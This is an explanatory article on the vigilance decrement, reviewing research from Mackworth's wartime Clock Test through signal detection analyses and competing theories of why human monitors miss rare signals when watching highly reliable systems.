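# Vigilance decrement when humans monitor highly reliable systems

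## What is the vigilance decrement, and how was it found?

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of signals the longer they keep watch. A signal is any event the observer must report, such as a blip on a radar screen, a weapon in a bag or the failure of an automatic system. The decline appears when signals are rare and come at unpredictable times, and the observer has little to do between them except keep looking or listening. The psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory in the 1940s. It has since become a practical concern wherever people monitor a process that mostly runs well. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on how tank crews and similar teams keep watch, gives the examples of factory inspection, air traffic control, nuclear power plants, long-distance driving and the monitoring of patients' vital signs.

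People can miss signals because they have been watching for a long time, because the signals are rare, or because they have come to rely on a machine and no longer check it closely for failures. Discussions of "vigilance" often treat these as the same effect, although they have different causes and take different experiments to demonstrate.

### Radar over the Bay of Biscay

In the Second World War the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command hunted German submarines from the air. Its aircraft carried a radar called A.S.V., which could detect ships and surfaced submarines beyond the range of the naked eye, in darkness or poor visibility. Much of the hunt took place over the Bay of Biscay, because U-boats based in the occupied French ports had to cross it to reach the Atlantic convoys. A U-boat could do all its surface running at night, when it charged its batteries. To attack it then, an aircraft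 had to find it by radar and light it up with a searchlight or flares, so the attack depended heavily on one man watching a small screen. *Operational Research in the R.A.F.*, an official history, describes the sighting and attack of a U-boat as fleeting, with a few minutes deciding whether several hundred hours of flying had been worthwhile.

The radar operators missed more blips the longer they watched. The National Academies note that they seemed adequately trained and motivated. The submarines they missed went on to attack Allied shipping, and the Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) reports that he set out to determine how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be.

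### The Clock Test

Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to a single, simple task. An observer watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. The pointer jumped forward by the same small distance every second. Occasionally it jumped twice that distance, and the observer had to report this "double jump" by pressing a key.

Accounts of the signal rate differ. Shalev gives twelve double jumps in twenty minutes, while popular retellings such as Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* give about twelve per half-hour. Both can be right if all twelve signals fell within twenty minutes of each half-hour. On the half-hour figure, about one in 150 of the 1,800 jumps was a signal. The share of judged items that are signals is called prevalence. The event rate is the number of items, signals or not, that the observer must judge per minute, which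 here is sixty.

Some observers watched for one hour, others for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour's rest in between. On the two-hour watch, detection was best in the first half-hour. It was about 10 percent lower in the second, according to the National Academies, and declined more gradually over the third and fourth. Shalev calls the drop drastic, which seems strong for a loss of that size, but it came strikingly early. The double jump was easy to see, but observers missed it more often because they had already been watching for half an hour.

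The half-hour's rest fully restored performance, which was directly relevant to the Air Force's question about shifts. Mackworth also tested two additions to the two-hour watch. In the first, observers had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made performance worse overall, but detection rose sharply when it came. In the second, another display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told observers beforehand to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this had no effect.

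*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, summarizes two further findings from Mackworth's later monograph. Telling observers how well they were doing reduced or abolished the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The telephone result looks at first like an exception, since the message was itself an exhortation. But the call was also an interruption, and Klein and Feltmate class it as one. The danger-zone briefing gave observers a reason to try harder without breaking into the watch at the critical moment, and it failed. So the likelier reading is that the interruption did the work and the encouragement did not, though the telephone condition alone cannot separate the two. The point matters for anyone tempted to deal with missed signals by issuing a reminder to be careful. (Breaks and feedback as remedies have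 a large literature of their own, which comes later.)

### How fast and how far detection falls

Other laboratories soon plotted their own curves. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three of them from a 1963 review by Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett. All three come from tasks with about thirty signals an hour, in which observers knew where on the display each signal would appear.

| Curve | Detection at the start | Detection at the end |
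|---|---|---|
| A | about 85% | about 75% |
| B | about 67% | just above 50%, at 120 minutes |
| C | about 72% | just above 50%, at 80 minutes |

All three curves fall, by about ten percentage points for A and roughly fifteen and twenty for B and C. The observers behind curve A detected more signals at the end of their watch than those behind B or C did at the beginning, so performance depends at least as much on the task as on how long people have been at it. Shalev's conclusion that people cannot keep up their performance over long periods also needs some qualification, because even the poorer groups were still catching about half of the signals after an hour or two.

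Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals to find the shape of the decline. He separated stationary signals, such as a spot of light that appears or brightens, from moving ones, such as a jumping pointer. For stationary signals, the loss was quick, small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes, and for moving signals it was larger. Teichner assumed that eye fatigue caused the extra loss, but he had no separate measurement of fatigue to support this. If he was right, part of the decline Mackworth measured with his moving pointer came from eye fatigue and not from a failure of attention.

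Teichner also harshly criticized the studies he reviewed. Hardly any had established how well people could detect the signal when they were fresh and alert, so there was no proper baseline for measuring a decline. Most of the observers had had very little practice. Many experimenters reported one figure for each twenty or thirty minutes, which hides the part of the curve where performance changes fastest. Mackworth's half-hour figures have the same problem, so they don't show that people are fine for thirty minutes and then get worse. In later work cited by the National Academies, at least half of the eventual loss occurred in the first fifteen minutes, and on especially demanding tasks the decline appears within the first few.

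*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports fourteen experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of twenty red lamps, which lit up one after another so that a light seemed to circle the ring. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. Trainees who watched alone for ninety minutes detected fewer signals in the second half-hour than in the first, and stayed at the lower level for the third. The decline appeared both at 24 signals an hour and at six. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which people also took longer and longer to respond to the signals they did detect over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

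The decline is very common but not universal. In several experiments of the 1960s, observers watched complex displays in which any of 6 to 36 sources could produce a signal, and their performance fell little or not at all over several hours. The National Academies point out that these observers still missed many signals.

Besides radar operators, Coastal Command depended on lookouts who searched the sea by eye, and their performance was steady over a ten-hour flight. Some officials took this as a sign that the crews were performing well throughout. According to Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency*, the Command's operational researchers concluded instead that bored crews were paying little attention from start to finish. The record of sightings could not have settled the matter, because if most of the decline in performance happens within the first half-hour, a ten-hour record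 would look nearly flat with or without that early decline.

### What the percentage of detections leaves out

Mackworth and most of those who followed him counted the signals that people detected, but that count alone doesn't fully describe an observer's performance. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, completes the description.

The theory starts from four possible outcomes, which Gawron (2019) sets out in *The Watching*. If there is a signal, the observer either reports it (a hit) or fails to (a miss). If there is no signal, the observer either reports one anyway (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The theory supposes that every item, signal or not, produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Signals produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell-shaped distributions for signals and non-signals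 overlap. The observer cannot be certain about items in the overlap, and so has to choose a threshold and report any item whose evidence exceeds it.

Two numbers describe the situation. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A higher value means that the observer demands more evidence and makes fewer reports. (Older papers often use another measure of the criterion, β, which also rises as the observer becomes more cautious.) Both can be worked out from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, using the function *z*, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations:

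d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose two baggage screeners, Ruth and Omar, each judge 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a forbidden item. Each finds 80 of the 100, so their detection rates are the same, but Ruth also stops 45 of the 900 harmless bags, while Omar stops 270.

| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 45 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Omar | 80 | 270 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

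Ruth is much better at telling the bags apart. Omar matches her hits only because he raises the alarm more readily, and he is right less than a quarter of the time when he does, compared with nearly two-thirds for her.

The same reasoning applies to one person at two moments. If Ruth's hits fall from 80 to 70 after half an hour, she may have become more cautious while still telling the bags apart as well as before (d′ still 2.49). Her false alarms should then fall too, from 45 to about 22. Alternatively, she may be no more cautious (*c* still 0.40) but worse at telling the bags apart, and her false alarms should then rise to about 83. A curve like Mackworth's would look the same in both cases. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of them happens on a real watch.

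### Time, rarity and trust

With these terms in hand it is possible to separate the three effects more exactly.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well observers detect signals as a watch goes on. To show it, an experimenter compares the same observers early and late in a watch, on the same task and with signals equally frequent throughout, as Mackworth did in his clock test.

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when signals become rare, and it does not require a long watch. Researchers can measure it by comparing two short sessions that differ only in how common signals are, for example half of the items in one and one in a hundred in the other.

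Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, so that failures go undetected. To study it, an experimenter needs an automated system that sometimes fails, and measures the catch rate, which is the share of failures that the human monitor detects. The useful comparison is with people who face the same failures but have less reason to rely on the machine, for instance because they are doing the job by hand. The Clock Test provides no evidence about automation complacency, because no machine was doing the observers' work.

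The effect of time on watch can be hard to separate from the effect of rare signals. Teichner observed that experimenters usually gave people a short practice session in which signals came much more often than on the watch itself. People trained this way start the watch expecting frequent signals and gradually learn that they are rare. If they then become more reluctant to report signals, hits will fall with time on watch, but the underlying cause is the rarity of signals. The National Academies suggest this kind of adjustment as one explanation of the decrement. This is a good reason to look closely at the practice session before attributing a fall in hits to the length of the watch.

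A highly reliable system exposes the person who monitors it to all three effects at once. Failures become rarer as reliability rises. Suppose a monitor reviews sixty cases an hour, each already handled by an automated system. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the monitor meets six failures an hour on average. At 99 percent, there is one about every 100 minutes. At 99.9 percent, there is one about every seventeen hours, and nearly nine in ten two-hour watches contain no failures. By comparison, Mackworth's observers had about two dozen signals an hour.

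Reliable systems also create the kind of watch during which detection declines. According to the National Academies, automation has moved operators from controlling a process to supervising one, and the old radar operator's problem returns whenever the equipment malfunctions. Unlike an unreliable machine, which keeps its operator busy, a reliable one may run for hours without requiring any action, and so without the kind of interruption that revived Mackworth's observers.

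Trust comes from the same record of success. A monitor who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row has some reason to check the next one less carefully. If a system is right 99.9 percent of the time, a person could approve a hundred cases without checking them and have more than a 90 percent chance of missing no failures. Even when a failure does get past, often nothing reveals it at the time, so the monitor gets no more feedback than the men at the clock did.

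## What fails as a watch goes on, and why?

When hits fall during a watch, observers may have adopted a stricter criterion or become less sensitive. They may also have lapses, moments when they don't take in the display at all.

An observer with a stricter criterion still reports obvious signals but lets doubtful ones go, while an observer in a lapse misses obvious and doubtful signals alike. A supervisor may be able to loosen an observer's criterion by changing what they expect or the consequences they face for a false alarm, but this doesn't help an observer who can no longer tell signals from the background.

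### The conflict of 1963

In 1961 Donald Broadbent, of the Applied Psychology Research Unit in Cambridge, told a symposium on vigilance that he suspected a change of criterion during a watch. According to *The vigilance decrement*, the idea was so new that one participant misunderstood it, and Broadbent drew the overlapping distributions on the blackboard to explain.

In a 1963 study by Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, observers graded how confident they were in each judgement. Each grade of confidence works as a separate criterion, so one watch yields several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which makes d′ easier to estimate. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion grew stricter with time while d′ held steady. But hits did not fall in this study, so the observers had not shown the decline that Broadbent and Gregory were trying to explain.

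In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor published the opposite result. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even under forced choice, where observers must say which of several alternatives contained the signal. Because they cannot hold back a report, a stricter criterion cannot explain that decline.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965, with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and a slightly brighter flash as the signal, and again found no fall in sensitivity (d′). They suggested that sensitivity falls only when a task requires difficult adjustments of the senses. Klein and Feltmate think this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity fell in tasks with d′ anywhere from 1 to 3, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

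Jane Mackworth used brighter flashes as signals and found that sensitivity fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the steady clock with the jumping clock of the original Clock Test, and found a loss of sensitivity only with the steady one. The decline in the original test, which started the field, may therefore have involved no loss of sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed several dozen studies. The criterion almost always became stricter, and often that accounted for the entire fall in hits. Where researchers found a significant loss of sensitivity, it was about 20 percent.

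### Fast events and a remembered standard

In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He called tasks that require this comparison successive. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs for the judgement is present at once, as when judging whether one of two lights is dimmer than the other.

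His first experiment used sounds at 15 or 30 a minute, over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous version, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a burst with a tone inside it. In the successive version, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one, which listeners could recognize only by remembering the usual loudness. About one sound in fifteen was a signal throughout. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion in each. Sensitivity fell only in the successive version at 30 sounds a minute.

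The simultaneous task may instead have protected listeners because it required them to pick something out of noise. To check this, Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. When both lights dimmed slightly, observers had to remember the usual brightness, and their sensitivity fell over time. When only one dimmed, observers could compare it with the other, and hits fell but sensitivity did not. The same happened when the signal was a small circle inside one of the lights.

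Klein and Feltmate are not sure that memory is the critical factor. A slightly louder tone is nearly identical to the tones around it, and the brain responds less and less to a repeated event, a process called habituation. Habituation to the ordinary tones could weaken the response to the louder one without affecting the response to a tone inside a noise burst. Parasuraman's experiments cannot rule this out. He also never meant his rule to imply that sensitivity must fall whenever its two conditions hold. The Clock Test, with sixty jumps a minute and a jump size to remember, seems to meet both, yet Jane Mackworth found no loss of sensitivity on it.

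In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity declined in the vast majority. The average effect was 0.73, pulled above the median of 0.55 by a few very large effects. The researchers divided each fall in sensitivity by the error term for the effect of time, which leaves out most of the stable differences between people. An effect of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that sensitivity fell by 73 percent, or by three-quarters of the ordinary spread between observers.

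Event rate affected sensitivity much as Parasuraman had proposed, but only for some tasks. For successive judgements of sensory properties such as brightness, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at sixty events a minute. For judgements of letters or digits, a faster rate increased the loss to about 0.5 in simultaneous tasks and slightly reduced it in successive ones. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity occur in many more situations than Parasuraman's rule allows.

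### The false-alarm floor

Two decades later, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity came from how researchers calculate it. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. But observers in many modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms even at the start, so only hits can fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity.

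An invented observer shows how large the error can be. Her true d′ is 4 from beginning to end, and only her criterion changes, from 1.0 to 1.5. Rearranging the two formulas for d′ and *c* gives her hit and false-alarm rates:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Her hit rate falls from 84 percent at the start (z(H) = 1.0) to 69 percent by the end (z(H) = 0.5), and her true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13 percent to 0.02 percent. If she judges 200 non-signals in each period, she will most likely make no false alarms in either. A researcher cannot use a rate of zero, because *z* of zero is minus infinity. The usual correction is to count half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.25 percent and a *z* of −2.81 in both periods.

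| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| True d′ | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| True c | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Hits | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms expected in 200 non-signals | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Measured d′ | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Measured c | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The researcher would report that the observer had lost half a unit of sensitivity when she had lost none, and would measure only half of the real change in her criterion.

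The same problem affects A′, another measure of sensitivity, which many vigilance researchers use and which supposedly needs no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. When there are no false alarms, the formula for A′ reduces to 0.75 + H/4, where H is the hit rate, so A′ is just the hit rate on another scale. For the observer in the table, it would fall from 0.96 to 0.92. Klein and Feltmate reported a fall about half as large, from 0.905 to 0.886, in an earlier experiment, and they now treat it with suspicion.

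They also describe simulations from 2021 in which McCarley, Yamani and Gyles compared several measures. A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity. A measure called Az, calculated after adding half a response to each count, was little affected by the floor. This is consistent with the table, where d′ showed a spurious loss despite much the same correction. The loss is also present in Az, but it looks small because the scale ends at 1. The measured d′ values of 3.8 and 3.3 correspond to an Az of about 0.996 and 0.990, and a genuine loss of the same size would be just as hard to see.

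The artefact also appears in real data. Luna and colleagues gave a large sample a computer test in which people respond to the direction of an arrow and also watch for arrows that sit slightly too high or too low. Measured sensitivity fell over time only among people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero, not among those who began with a relatively high rate.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested their argument with an online task in which words appeared one at a time for a fifth of a second. People pressed a key when they saw a four-legged animal, as they did in ten of every hundred words. For one group, the other ninety were ordinary nouns such as "apple" and "phone". For the second group, ten of those ninety were lures, animals without four legs such as "canary" and "lobster", which were easy to report by mistake. When the researchers counted responses to every word, sensitivity seemed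 to fall in both groups. When they compared the animals only with the lures, which drew enough false alarms to measure, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected that Thomson and his co-authors had tested people online, in uncontrolled surroundings, for only twelve minutes, and had left out decades of research on expectancy and workload. They also argued that the floor effect distorts measured criteria as well as measured sensitivity. Finally, they argued that the lures turned a two-way decision into one with three overlapping distributions (ordinary words, lures and signals), which allows for two criteria and three values of d′.

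The invented observer shows that the point about the criterion is correct, but in her case the floor hid part of a real change of criterion, which hardly helps the argument for a loss of sensitivity. The objection about three distributions also seems weaker than it looks, because people had only one key and one question to answer, so a single criterion can describe their choices between lures and signals. Fraulini and colleagues add that, under a resource-depletion theory, the many ordinary words should have drained the capacity that people needed to tell signals from lures. Sensitivity to that difference should then have fallen, but it did not.

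The same five critics then repeated the experiment in a laboratory, testing 130 students with the original words (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). Hits fell over time, sharply in the group with lures, though that group partly recovered towards the end. False alarms also fell, and the criterion became stricter. Measured sensitivity rose on d′, on A′ and in the analysis restricted to lures. They warn against drawing general conclusions from the restricted analysis, and they noticed that the lures had lowered hits as well as raising false alarms, so the two versions were not equally hard from the start. Even so, the experiment does not support the loss of sensitivity that they had set out to defend.

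The floor on false alarms is unlikely to account for every such loss in the literature. It biases results most on easy tasks, where false alarms are rarest, whereas See and colleagues found larger losses on demanding tasks. It also cannot explain Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result. But pooling 138 conditions does not remove a bias that many of them share, so the average of 0.73 is probably too high.

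Researchers could avoid the floor by designing tasks that produce more false alarms. Harry Jerison objected in the 1970s that observers on a real watch make few false alarms, so a task that forces them to make more may no longer be a vigilance task. The problem persists. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, notes that researchers still rely heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple response times.

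### Looking without seeing

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer takes in every item. Jerison and Pickett questioned this in 1963, suggesting that the decline might depend on whether people attend to the display at all.

Lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity and a shift toward caution at the same time. Ruth, the invented baggage screener, finds 80 percent of forbidden items and stops 5 percent of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a *c* of 0.40. Suppose that late in her shift she doesn't pay attention to one bag in ten and lets all of those through, but screens the rest exactly as before. Her hits fall to 72 percent and her false alarms to 4.5 percent. The formulas now give a d′ of 2.28 and a *c* of 0.56, so she appears both less sensitive and more cautious. Lapses could also explain Mackworth and Taylor's result, because forced choice removes the effect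 of the criterion, but an observer who wasn't looking still has to guess.

To separate the possibilities, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it, which gives an S-shaped curve. If people become stricter, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss even signals that would be obvious to anyone looking. Guesses raise the bottom, because people sometimes report a signal when there is plainly nothing there.

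McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves for the first and last blocks of a visual watch. By the last block, their 99 young adults had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to results from 553 people who had taken the arrow test. They found changes in the criterion and the lapse rate but not in sensitivity. They pointed out that McCarley and Yamani's task required people to keep a standard in memory, and that this memory might have faded while perception stayed the same. The same explanation would fit Parasuraman's successive tasks.

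Later results cast doubt even on the idea that memory of the standard fades. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, reports a test that should have favoured a loss of sensitivity, because the task was fast and participants had to remember a standard. The 356 participants made forty judgements a minute, reporting when two small marks, partly hidden by flickering noise, were further apart than a set distance. The analysis gave decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer guesses of "signal", and decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study, very probably McCarley and Yamani's, and traced the apparent loss of sensitivity to a flaw in the statistical model. Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, had already found the same three changes in an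 online watch. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses, in a preregistered replication.

A simpler way to expose lapses is to make people respond to everything. In most vigilance tasks, people who don't respond may have decided there was no signal, or they may not have been paying attention. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images and asked them to judge each one as short or long. One in ten stayed on the screen for 2.04 seconds instead of 1.64. Over time, people gave fewer "long" responses, both correct and incorrect. The criterion rose and d′ did not change. People also left more images unanswered over time, but these omissions did not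 cause the change in criterion.

So the shift in criterion explains most of the decline in hits, at least in tasks that require people to see or hear a small difference. Lapses also become more common, though the increase can be quite small. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, people acted as cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and had to judge whether the average was suspiciously high. The lapse rate among the 180 people analysed rose from about 5 percent in the first four minutes to about 7 percent in the last four. On its own, the change in lapses and guesses would have lowered their hit rate by between one and two percentage points. Lapses on that scale could not have produced the falls of ten to twenty points in the older curves, though twelve minutes is a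 short watch and lapses may become more common on a longer one.

### Four explanations

None of this explains why people become stricter or stop attending. Psychologists have proposed many reasons, and four of them still shape the debate.

The most popular explanation for the vigilance decrement, known as resource depletion, is that attention draws on limited mental resources, and continuous watching uses them up faster than the brain can replenish them. Joel Warm and his colleagues developed this account.

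A rival view is that the capacity remains but is used for other things. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed one version, called resource control, in which people lose control over their attention as a watch continues, or choose to relax it, and their attention drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed an older version, in which repetitive work makes people mindless, so that they respond by routine and withdraw effort.

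Expectancy theory attributes the decrement to what observers expect, not to tiredness or distraction. James Deese suggested in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have come and use it to predict the next one. Angus Craig developed this in 1978 into an account based on probability matching, in which people adjust how many signals they report to match how many they believe there are.

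Finally, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed in 2011 that the task's goal fades from mind. On their account, the mind gets used to a constant goal, much as it gets used to a constant sound, and a brief switch to something else reactivates the goal.

These accounts make different predictions, but their proponents have rarely stated them exactly. Two reviewers complained as early as 1962 that theories of vigilance were too loosely formulated to test. Some of the entries below are therefore inferences from each theory's assumptions.

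| Explanation | Workload ratings | Breaks | Signal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | High, especially on demanding tasks | Longer rests restore more | Matters little if the event rate stays the same |
| Wandering attention | Low if people are mindless, but possibly high if they struggle to stay on task | Any interruption that recaptures attention may be enough | Frequent signals should help by bringing attention back |
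| Expectancy | No clear prediction | Rest alone should do little | The decline depends on how far people overestimate the rate at first |
| Fading goal | No clear prediction | A brief change of task is enough | Frequent signals may keep the goal active |

**Workload.** People used to assume that watching for rare signals was dull but easy. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues used workload ratings to test whether performance declines because attention is depleted or because people become mindless. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes, watching pictures of parts. Each part was a large dot with a smaller dot on either side, and it was damaged if one of the small dots was too far from the centre. Twenty parts appeared each minute, and one in twenty was damaged.

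Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for every good part and did nothing for a damaged one, a procedure that Robertson's group had devised to make people respond by routine. Detection fell in both groups, and more steeply among the students who pressed for damaged parts. If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, the routine version should have felt less demanding, but both groups rated the workload as high, with almost identical averages. Both also reported more worry and distress than a separate group who had sorted cards.

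These results count against the idea that people on watch make little effort. They are weaker evidence for depletion, which Grier and colleagues supported mainly by ruling out mindlessness. Only sixteen people rated their workload in each version, too few to exclude a moderate difference. The card-sorters worked for just four minutes, so their ratings may differ partly because their task was shorter. Each student gave a single rating at the end, which cannot show whether mental resources ran down during the task. The results are also compatible with resource control, because repeatedly bringing a wandering mind back to the dots for 50 minutes could be exhausting.

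The cybersecurity task shows more clearly that mental effort can be high without a loss of discrimination. Participants rated their effort at about 80 out of 100, yet they became slightly better at estimating the average of the numbers, perhaps through practice or because they learned to take in all four. Gyles and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent with depletion, under which prolonged effort should make discrimination worse.

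Defenders of depletion also cite measurements of blood flow to the brain. Fraulini and colleagues summarize studies in which its speed declined over a watch, and declined more in successive tasks, which place heavier demands on memory. This pattern would fit a dwindling resource, but blood flow would also decline if people were gradually disengaging from the task, so the measurements don't show that a resource has run out. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion the most popular account of the decrement but "qualitative and vague".

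**Breaks.** Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour's rest, as depletion predicts, but detection also rose sharply after the telephone message, without any rest. Experiments from 1958 are also mixed. H. M. Jenkins greatly reduced the decline by interrupting a watch for 30 seconds every five minutes, which seems very little time for a depleted supply to recover. P. D. McCormack gave people a single interruption after 40 minutes and found that a longer one improved their response times more, as depletion predicts. If an interruption only had to recapture attention or revive a goal, its length should not have mattered so much.

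Ariga and Lleras designed their experiment to test the fading-goal theory directly. Observers kept digits in memory while they watched for visual signals. Detection fell steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who had to recall them now and then during the watch. Recalling digits added work and gave no rest, so under a simple depletion theory it should not have helped. William Helton and Paul Russell responded in 2012 with *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, and the effect does not seem reliable enough to support a theory. Even if it were reliable, recalling digits might help by interrupting daydreams, and resource control would then explain the effect just as well.

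Expectancy theory has the most difficulty explaining why breaks restore performance. Someone who has learned that signals are rare should still know it after half an hour's rest, yet Mackworth's observers returned to their initial level of performance. The theory could account for this by assuming that people forget the signal rate during the break or expect a fresh start, but with such assumptions it could fit almost any result.

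Expectancy best explains the findings on signal rate. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people typically begin by reporting more signals than there are, then cut back towards the true number.

A stricter criterion alone can produce a decrement of the usual size. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 items, 50 of which are signals, and begins with a *c* of 0.5. She would report 98 items, of which 35 are hits and 63 are false alarms. If she becomes stricter until she makes about 50 reports, her *c* rises to about 0.95, with 26 hits and 24 false alarms. Her hit rate has fallen from 69 to 52 percent, much like the middle of the older curves, although she is as alert and as sensitive as when she started and a larger share of her reports are correct.

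Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment is consistent with this account. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and varied the proportion of rows with one oversized disc from 2 to 36 percent. The criterion became stricter over time, more so when signals were rarer, but d′ did not change. Depletion would not obviously predict the effect of signal rarity, because every group inspected the same number of rows.

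Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig thought probability matching resulted from poor training and so was not typical of vigilance. But such training seems to have been common, because practice sessions often contained far more signals than the watch itself. Observers who learn the true signal rate in training should show less of a decline.

The cybersecurity task offers a partial check. Half of the practice trials contained signals, compared with one in five during the watch. That drop should make people stricter, but their criterion didn't move. However, the instructions had told them that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it, and that signals would become rarer, so they had little need to work out a criterion from experience. They did adapt when they lapsed and had to guess, guessing "signal" 70 percent of the time at first and 56 percent later. Hits barely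 changed over the twelve minutes. Gyles and colleagues contrast this with another task using digits, in which no more than 2 percent of trials were signals and hits fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

Expectancy can explain why people guess differently during a lapse, but it cannot readily explain why lapses become more frequent. Wandering attention is the obvious candidate. The lapse rate in the cybersecurity task, about 6 percent overall, closely matches how often people in another study said, when asked, that their minds were off the task. But curves alone cannot distinguish a daydream from a distraction or a few seconds of sleep. A decrement can also occur without human daydreams. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders' detection of targets fell from about 57 percent to about 40 percent over three periods of some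 four minutes each, while people's fell from about 80 to 70 percent. In a later experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Similar curves may have different causes, but something as basic as habituation or falling alertness could contribute in both species.

Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would cover all the phenomena of vigilance, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Expectancy and wandering attention together account for most of the recent measurements. Expectancy makes people stricter about what they report as a signal, and wandering attention causes more lapses. Depletion is harder to defend now that its main evidence, a loss of sensitivity, has not appeared in several tests, including one designed to provoke it. If people become stricter because they learn that signals are rare, they should start to miss more signals as soon as they have learned this, whether or not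 they are tired and however long the watch is. The learning may take only a few minutes.

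## Why are rare things missed even on a short watch?

In the Clock Test and the tasks modelled on it, a signal lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. But rarity also causes many misses when an image stays on the screen until the searcher decides to move on, as a suitcase X-ray does. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who had no training in reading X-rays. The volunteers searched cluttered pictures of overlapping objects for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

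An experiment needs many pictures to include enough rare targets. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that volunteers judged about 2,000 pictures at low prevalence (which he gives as 2 percent, not 1) and only a few hundred at 50 percent. The volunteers for whom targets were rare therefore also searched for much longer, and an ordinary vigilance decrement could have caused some of their extra misses.

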